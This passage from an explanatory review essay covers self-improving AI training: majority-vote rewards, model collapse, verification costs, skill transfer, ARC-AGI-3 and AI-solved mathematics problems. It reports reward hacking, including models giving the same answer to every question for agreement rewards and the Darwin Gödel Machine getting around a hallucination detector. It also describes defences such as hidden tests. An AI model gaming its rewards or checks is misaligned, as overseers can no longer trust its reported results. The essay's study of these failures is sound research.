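The exact figures are uncertain because the reference models also make mistakes, but accuracy fell substantially in every column. The stricter check slowed the decline without stopping it.

### Why wrong votes do less harm than expected

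R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half its labels were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. (Co-author Chengsong Huang also led the work on R-Zero.) Each training step combines the adjustments from many problems, 256 in the paper's main runs. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. Wrong labels therefore do little damage unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

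Correct labels push in the same direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of problems. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of problems quadruples the useful signal but doubles the error.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. When they flipped 30% of the rewards at random, the step became smaller but kept its direction. Flipping the same share by a rule destroyed the direction. The rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. So in the 40% and 50% example, what the model learns from other problems may well outweigh the bad label.

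This result applies to single steps, and over a full training run the model with true labels still finished ahead. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when errors are shared, as with a widespread misconception, or when a model returns to the same problems until the errors build up. A proposer that keeps asking one kind of flawed question could produce such errors.

### A model as judge

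Essays, plans and explanations rarely match word for word, so a system cannot check them by picking the most common answer. Developers can have another model grade them instead. A high grade shows that an answer resembles those the grading model was trained to prefer, which can still be useful. For example, *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a separately trained classifier to judge a model's reasoning, because faulty steps can lead to a right final answer.

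A judge's errors tend to follow a pattern. If it overrates one kind of response, it does so on every problem, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from a learned reward model pointed measurably further from the true direction than updates from majority voting did. Kuba and colleagues' solver, which began answering most requests in Python, was exploiting a bias of this sort in its reward model. A flawed judge may still be the best check available for goals that no verifier can measure.

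### How training on one's own output ends in collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem. On two of the sets, the model's best results roughly matched those from training with true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy on new questions rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, so its samples always agreed.

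*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every sampled answer was 0, so the model received the full reward both times. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, all problems share this error, so adding more problems will not average it out.

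Collapse can also happen without a faulty reward. When a model trains on samples of its own output, rare material drops out by chance. If the model uses a particular solution method 1% of the time, the method has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. The next version then has no example of it to learn from and may lose it permanently. Over many rounds, this produces the loss of variety that Huang and colleagues suspect in R-Zero.

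Filtering helps if the filter can tell good examples from bad. For Pu and colleagues' coding problems, a filter can do this by running each program twice. R-Zero's filter relies only on agreement between the model's samples, but it still helps. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.7 on general reasoning tests instead of 31.2.

However, selecting examples by agreement involves a tradeoff between label accuracy and how much the model can learn. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that keeps only the examples on which its sampled answers largely agree, and finds their labels more accurate than those for the full set. But a model can learn more from questions with split votes, which R-Zero keeps. A modest amount of human labelling can ease the problem. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), training combined some labelled problems with carefully selected self-labelled ones,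 and the self-made labels became more accurate over three rounds.

New questions can help even without answers. The system in *RemoteZero* (2026) learned to answer geospatial questions without labels. On a fixed pool of questions, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when it was levelling off. Accuracy continued to improve when the researchers kept adding questions to the pool. As a simpler precaution, Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known correct answers and stopping training when accuracy on them starts to fall, which preserves the gains but also ends the training loop.

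### Reward hacking as a limit on the loop

A model that answers 0 to everything is an extreme case of reward hacking. Milder cases can arise wherever the measure differs from the aim, and better optimisers find more of them. Suppose one candidate program in a thousand exploits a bug in the test and gets a perfect score. A system that tries ten candidates has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. The exploit outscores legitimate solutions, so a system that finds it keeps it. A more capable system may work out where the bug is instead of finding it by chance. A verifier that is good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor, so a self-improving loop needs verifiers that improve along with the models.

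For example, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal was to reduce hallucinations, meaning invented claims, it sometimes found ways around the hallucination detector instead of making its answers more accurate.

AIDE² produced a more encouraging result. It ran through 100 rounds in eight days without supervision, rejecting about 90% of the proposed changes and keeping seven successive improvements. Huxiu reports that the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% on a family of tasks outside the improvement process, although the process did not specifically aim to reduce it. So greater skill does not always bring more cheating. But 32% is still high, and this is a single experiment by the company that built the system.

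As precautions, Weco let AIDE² see a public score but used a private score to decide which versions survived. It also gave each evaluation a fixed computing budget, so a version could not win just by using more computing power, and took the tasks from several fields. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scores work better than telling an agent not to cheat. An agent cannot easily tailor its work to a test it has never seen. However, choosing versions by their private score still favours lucky results and undetected exploits as well as real improvements. Over many rounds, a hidden test gradually becomes another target, so developers need to replace it from time to time.

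### What checking costs

Good checking can also take a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied agents that improve their own instructions, skills or surrounding code while the underlying model stays fixed. They gave two models a sequence of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, and counted every token the models read or wrote. The "RSI tax" is the number of tokens used for self-improvement rather than for the tasks.

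In three of the methods, checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of this tax. When the tokens spent on the tasks themselves are included, checking made up roughly half to three fifths of the total.

| Method | Checking as a share of self-improvement tokens | Checking as a share of all tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | – | – | 54.5% |
| RRSI | 93.6% | 61% | 54.9% |
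| EvoSkill | 78.1% | 54% | 55.4% |
| Meta-Harness | 74.8% | 48% | 57.1% |
| Simple notes | 0% | 0% | 59.2% |

Checking a change takes many tokens because it usually means rerunning the agent on earlier tasks, often in several versions. On one sequence, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions of itself and only 182 million to do the actual tasks. About 53% of Meta-Harness's self-improvement tokens went to versions that no later task used.

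The method that used the fewest tokens did best. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its recent failures and rewrote a short note to itself, without testing whether the new note was better. This method used an average of 66% to 71% fewer tokens than the three token-intensive methods. The differences in accuracy are small, and Zhang and colleagues say repeated runs are needed to confirm them.

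The note-taking method still needed a verifier. It identified its failed tasks using benchmark tests that people had already written. A system working on problems nobody had given it would have to produce such tests itself or find a substitute.

Testing fewer candidates also saves time. ELITE, a coding agent from November 2026, has several copies of itself try different changes, then reads their code and combines the compatible changes without first running each copy on the tasks. Huxiu reports that this raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. ELITE still checks that its code runs, and its developers had to run the full benchmark to find out that it had improved.

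## Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar problems

Practice on self-made problems helps a system improve itself only if the skill shows up on other problems too. Some of it does. Absolute Zero trained on nothing but short Python tasks, yet the model also got better at mathematics problems that people had written. But that model had already read a great deal of mathematics, so the training may only have brought out an ability it already had. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities in language models or just makes existing ones more reliable. (Whether a model's values and character carry over is a separate question, for *Learning judgement, wisdom and tradeoffs*.)

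### New abilities or more reliable ones

To tell the difference, researchers give a model many attempts at the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p, pass@k equals

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Testing it with a single attempt would usually miss that it can solve the problem.

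Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Their mathematics tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

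With that many attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model answered 25 of these hardest problems correctly, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also caught up on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

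Training can raise a model's average score while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%.

Reinforcement learning is prone to this because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 1,250 batches of eight attempts will include a success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model.

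Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, could widen the range of problems a model can solve. This does little for the most capable system, which has no stronger model to learn from. They also thought that longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment might make reinforcement learning more effective.

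Nvidia researchers trained a model for longer and on a wider mix of tasks than usual in ProRL (2025). They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that its base model could not, no matter how many attempts the base model had.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning could let a model solve problems it could not solve before. Training improves the small steps that the model already gets right some of the time, and the model then chains them into full solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost never include a success. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will get the whole solution right 35% of the time. Judged by pass@k, the model has a new ability, but training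 only made ten old ones more reliable, so part of the dispute is about what counts as one ability.

It is harder to say whether training can teach a model a step that it never gets right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from their earlier training, but it describes the evidence for completely new skills as unclear. It also cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

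Researchers have also studied how training changes models internally. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's adjustable values change along a nearly straight line during training. According to the paper, this suggests that training mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that were dominant from the start. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic, where training changed a model's answers without reshaping its internal representation of errors.

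By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to reasoning) that were inactive early in training and active by the end. It concludes that the training built them from scratch. That conclusion may be too strong, since a base model might be capable of a kind of reasoning it rarely uses.

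As of 2026, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it sometimes gets right into long solutions, and much weaker evidence that it can teach steps the model never gets right. The order of problems therefore matters for a self-improving system. If the system generates problems of gradually increasing difficulty, its solver can learn to solve much harder problems than it could at first.

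### Learning from invented programs alone

Reinforcement learning can clearly create abilities in Go, where AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. This is harder to test with language models because they have already trained on so much text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by starting with two small networks whose adjustable values were random. They then tested whether self-play helped with text, images and sound that neither network had trained on.

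One network, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation. Every string of instructions in this language runs without crashing. Each program produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. In every round, the learner trains on new programs, altered versions of earlier successful ones, and repeats of some old programs.

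Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, just as Pu and colleagues' proposer learned to write programs with arbitrary outputs. They chose this reward instead:

| g · P(θ_half − θ_now) |

Here g is the direction in which the program's output would push the learner's adjustable values, and P rescales each value by the current size of its training steps. θ_now is the current setting of those values, and θ_half is their setting halfway through the training so far. The reward is large when the output pushes the values strongly along the line they have been moving. A sequence the learner has mastered hardly pushes them, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions, so both earn little.

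By round 512, the generator had written a program that produced the Fibonacci numbers. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one. A fresh learner also learned more from the data of later generators than from that of earlier ones.

To measure transfer, the researchers fitted the learner's prediction error on each kind of natural data to the formula

L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵇ,

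where C is the computing power used for self-play and E is a floor that the error never goes below. If b is 0.123, as it was for web text, ten times as much computing power removes about 25% of the error above the floor. The next table converts the exponents in this way and compares them with published results for models trained directly on the same kind of data.

| Data | Error above the floor removed by ten times the computing power, self-play | The same, direct training |
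|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Small images | 28% | 14–21% |
| Speech (8-bit audio) | 45% | 24–28% |
| Formal mathematics | 26% | 32% |
| C programs | 23% | 32% |

These are rates of improvement, so the learner did not necessarily predict web text better than a model trained on it. The learner's lowest possible error is higher than that model's, because it cannot learn through self-play what words mean or who won an election. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and separate them from universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which appears in all kinds of data.

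Some of the skill also carried over to new tasks. The learner could reverse a string and look up paired items with almost 100% accuracy after seeing a few examples, without further training. Learners trained on randomly sampled programs could do little of this. Learners trained on artificial grammars did better than the self-play learner on text and code but worse on images, music and speech, probably because people had designed those grammars to resemble language.

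Self-play was also a useful start for ordinary training. A 24-million-parameter model that began from the self-play version needed 320 million tokens of sound data instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million. The difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These savings don't count the self-play training itself, though the test used one self-play model for all three kinds of data.

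All of the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model was more than 160 times as large. The researchers used text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had a small influence on the result. More importantly, they measured only prediction and simple pattern-following. The results support the idea that skill from self-made problems can transfer, but do not show a system learning to prove theorems or run experiments this way.

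### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent plays a game without knowing the rules or the goal. It sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to find out what each action does. The test's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the games require no language or outside knowledge and that people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two participants, though not necessarily all, beat each game, and the designers dropped or revised any that were too difficult.

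An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The Decoder explains that the ratio of human actions to agent actions is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns about 25% for a level. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described common failures, such as mistaking a game for a familiar one from the training data or beating a level without learning how the game worked.

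By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on games whose contents are not public. OpenAI then found that the set-up was limiting the model's performance by discarding its earlier reasoning, and enabled two settings that let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

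In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further without changing the model. Their system, Schema, makes the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95% on the public games, where the model alone had scored 13%. Schema reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result for each, which will have helped somewhat. Still, most of the improvement came from giving the model a way to test and remember its guesses.

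GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. In a run with retained reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, played itself millions of times to master one game, and it started with the rules. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with retained reasoning.

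Such quick learning happens in the model's working text and notes, while its adjustable values stay the same. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an especially clear example. The agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files. It scored 75.56% using an openly available model on a single graphics card, with no training on the test games.

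Counting actions favours AI in one respect, because it doesn't limit how long a model can think between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or at least $170 a game, since at most 110 of the 135 games are non-public. Human participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The comparison also leaves out what each side learned before the test, which for Astra includes more text than a person could ever read.

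ARC Prize points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and does not regard Astra as having reached general intelligence. These games are still a better test of unfamiliar problems than most commercial video games. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, for example, but the internet is full of guides to that game.

### Open problems in mathematics

Some problems in mathematics are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because no one has solved them. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the result as an existence proof that AI can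 contribute significantly to research mathematics.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time they wrote. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is far too little for thousands of agents to have worked on each problem.

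One of those papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

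According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%. The AI results would be less impressive if they were mostly counterexamples, because a long search can sometimes find those.

The proofs often combine known methods in new ways. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The paper on the weaker Riemann result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another proof deals with whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. People had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions in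 the way they needed, and the model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

In the terms of the earlier dispute, the models may have done much of this by combining existing skills. People do most mathematics that way too, and it was enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. We can't tell from these results how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because the leading companies have also improved everything else about their models. But given the results, it is hard to argue that training on checkable answers limits a model to solutions it could have copied.

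Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof checker can pick out one correct proof from any number of failures, so a low success rate matters less than in other fields, and pass@k becomes a practical measure of what a system can achieve. Famous problems come with an exact statement and often with decades of partial results. People had also already decided that these problems were worth solving. The section *Choosing which problems are worth solving* covers whether AI can pose comparable ones. djbinder's ranking by mentions favours problems that many people have already studied, so it is weaker evidence of how AI would do on a question with almost no literature.

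Results in much of AI research are harder to check than proofs. The Claude agents' result on supervising stronger models, for example, did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A finding that is correct for a small model may be wrong for a larger one, and no proof checker can detect that in advance.

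## Choosing which problems are worth solving

People posed the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. Choosing such problems takes research taste. Anthropic still counts this as a human advantage, along with knowing which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed four leading AI companies in early 2026. It saw no sign that any of them let AI agents decide research priorities or budgets, as Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste*.

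### Why an instant prover would not be enough

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that automating proof would leave much of mathematics undone, because there are too many possible questions to try them all. Suppose a statement is a string of 50 symbols from an alphabet of 20. There are 20⁵⁰ such strings, or about 10⁶⁵. A machine that settled one every microsecond would need more than 10⁵¹ years to settle them all. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, the machine would need more than 10³¹ years.

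There are too many possible questions to look at each one, even for a microsecond, so being able to recognise an interesting question would not be enough. A good mathematician somehow goes almost straight to the promising questions without generating the rest. Ord sees no obvious way to teach AI this skill, because there is no good training data for it and no reward that a machine could check. Published papers seldom record the questions that people considered and dropped.

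Ord also suggests that finding the question can be half of the work or more. Specifying a string of 50 symbols takes about 216 bits. If the string is a yes-or-no conjecture, the answer accounts for one of those bits and the question for the other 215. However, a dull statement of the same length also takes 216 bits, so the bit count measures how many alternatives there were, not how good the choice was or how hard it was to make.

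The counting argument rules out blind enumeration, but language models don't enumerate questions blindly. A model that has read thousands of mathematics papers will write questions that resemble the ones in them. Ord allows that the skill of asking questions may have "come for free" with this training, but finds "very little evidence either way".

Ord considers opening new fields even more important. The ancient Greeks could have invented probability theory, for instance, but until someone did, nobody could ask a question about variance.

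### Rewards for choosing well

Schmidhuber, who devised PowerPlay, proposed rewarding a system for learning progress, or how much its errors shrink as it practises. Suppose a system is learning to predict three sequences. It already predicts the first perfectly. The second is a series of coin flips, so the system is wrong half the time however long it practises. On the third, its error rate falls from 40% to 25%. Only the third sequence earns a reward, which steers the system away from both noise and things it already knows. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a problem is important. The system would earn it steadily by memorising a telephone directory, and might earn nothing for years on an important problem before solving it.

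Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, rewards a system for producing results unlike those in an archive of its earlier ones. This can stop it from getting stuck on one approach. But someone has to decide how to measure the difference, and most things that nobody has tried are not worth trying. For example, perhaps nobody has ever multiplied the digits of the millionth prime number by 17 and added them up, but there is little reason to.

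Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that both methods define what is interesting by the system's own history. *OMNI* (2023) brings in human interests by using a language model to pick tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. The idea is that a model trained on so much human writing has absorbed some sense of what people find worthwhile. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model reads a few related tasks from an archive and proposes a new one, then compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive to decide whether it is interestingly new. One weakness is that the model may simply recognise the kinds of things people have already praised.

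Gangloff tested how closely such a judge agrees with mathematicians, using Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. An open model with 32 billion parameters rated theorems from their statements alone. For comparison, Gangloff fitted a formula to measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the number of subfields the proof draws on. The table shows how often each method gave a higher rank to an item people had singled out than to one they had not, where guessing would score 50%.

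| What people had singled out | Measured features | Language model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results of a file | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| Theorems on curated lists | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| Theorems with a name | 83% | 77% | 84% |
| Main definitions of a file | 61% | 55% | – |

The language model's scores are more relevant to choosing questions, because many of the measured features depend on a proof, which the system would not have yet when choosing. Even these scores may be too high, since someone had already thought every theorem worth adding to the library. The judge did less well on finer choices. Gangloff had another model write dull variants of good theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge picked the original from its group 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random pick.

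Definitions were the hardest to judge in advance. Counting how often later results used them was the best way to tell which ones mattered, and it gave the right order 68% of the time. This fits Ord's emphasis on new concepts, whose value may become clear only after people have worked with them.

A system can also learn from which past ideas succeeded. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding models for picking the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, based on their titles and abstracts. Training on about 720,000 pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, slightly above the 82% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. The model did equally well on papers published after the training period. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics papers, from 64% to 71%.

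Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat in the judge's comparisons. A panel of three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's about 80% of the time.

Nobody carried out any of these ideas, so their real value is uncertain. Kanke describes an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. The models' advantage disappeared once researchers tried the ideas.

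Citations can reflect fashion and may take years to arrive. They also exist only for papers that someone wrote, so a model trained on them learns to choose among questions people already ask, not to find ones everybody has missed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead uses benchmark results, which at least show whether an idea worked. Small models trained this way matched or beat leading ones at predicting which of two ideas would do better. But the training covered only language-processing benchmarks, and the experiments did not establish whether the predictions help anyone choose what to work on.

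### Questions that AI has posed

Several experiments in 2026 supply some of the evidence that Ord found lacking. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) built an agent from two OpenAI models. One wrote research problems in differential geometry, and the other criticised them until they passed its review. Chen and Jiang judged many of the 665 resulting problems to be unknown to experts and worth studying, but they don't say how many, and they were assessing their own system. They also admit that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, a simple question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces that occupied mathematicians for about a century.

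*Moonshine* (2026), an agent built to pose conjectures, started from the classic Jacobian conjecture and formulated a related one for a class of neural networks. Posing variations like this is a normal part of mathematics, but it relies on people having found a fruitful problem first.

Some projects add a filter. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), AI referees search the literature and look for defects in each conjecture. A conjecture passes only if the referee seriously tries and fails to show that it is false, already known, easy or a routine variation. *MECA* (2026) tests whether its system can reach the conclusion of a real article it has not seen. The resulting score is fairly objective, but it gives no credit for a good question that nobody has asked.

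*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes a more demanding standard that the mathematician Bryan Birch proposed. Under this standard, a discovery made with a machine's help should, among other things, be important enough to spark new research. The standard is a poor training signal because it could take years to find out whether a conjecture meets it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) is the largest comparison with human choices. Six language models read the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

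Failing to match human papers is not necessarily a fault, since AI might find opportunities that people overlook. To check this, experts rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on how likely they were to succeed, and gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that no human paper shared. The experts could be wrong about unusual ideas, but their ratings give little reason to think that the models had found good directions that people had missed.

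### Choosing the next experiment

Much of research consists of smaller choices, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these choices, using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models read the record up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice.

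The judge preferred the model's choice in 51% of cases (about 66) for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% (about 83) for the best model of April 2026.

Anthropic points out that this is not a fair comparison of people and AI, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking 64% and 20% as rough guides, the model would win more often than the researcher only if the researcher chose badly at more than two thirds of all moments.

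The judge could also favour the model's suggestions because their style resembles its own. Hindsight gave the model a further advantage, because the judge had evidence that the researcher's choice had turned out badly, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed too. The second test shows that the judge does not always favour Claude, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

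The improvement between the two models is better evidence than either percentage alone, because both were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. It suggests that models are getting better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong, though people had still decided what to investigate.

Kanke gave AI agents more freedom. Six models read recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five small experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. They also ranked their proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked.

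A panel of models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Only about 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. An agent's top choice was the panel's favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke included no human researchers for comparison, and they might not have ranked their own ideas any better.

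Models look much stronger when someone else sets the problem and the scoring. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight machine-learning tasks. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. The study measured how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 10 hours where an expert needed 20 would have a multiplier of 2.

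The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert attempt on each task. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. Skilful use of known ideas therefore seems to be enough to match a good researcher on well-defined problems of this kind.

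### Whether AI research needs better questions

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) largely accepts Ord's description of mathematics but draws a different conclusion for AI. He notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, without being able to ask powerful questions. Mathematicians value most conjectures for the theories they may lead to, while AI companies mainly care whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can measure. Patel therefore expects persistent work on well-defined problems to be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics.

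Cindy Wu replied on X that someone first has to define the measure. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into targets that a system can pursue without gaming them, and collecting the data and training environments to do this. Wu argued that Patel had passed over that work by saying that AI would automate data.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text withheld from its training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Patel adds that a method developed for one target often works for others. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. As for data, a study that Patel helped fund found that better data explained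 more of the progress in pre-training (the text-prediction stage) than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

The Transformer example is a good answer to part of Wu's objection, because it shows that a narrow target can lead to a general improvement. But we know this in hindsight. Many other changes also improved translation scores, and someone had to judge which were worth trying elsewhere. The point about data also leads back to Wu's objection, since whether a filter improves the data depends on what researchers want the model to be good at.

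Measures also become less useful as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost exactly the ability that Patel mentions, learning an unfamiliar game, and the best models have already nearly reached its top score. Researchers will have to design harder games to learn anything more from this kind of test.

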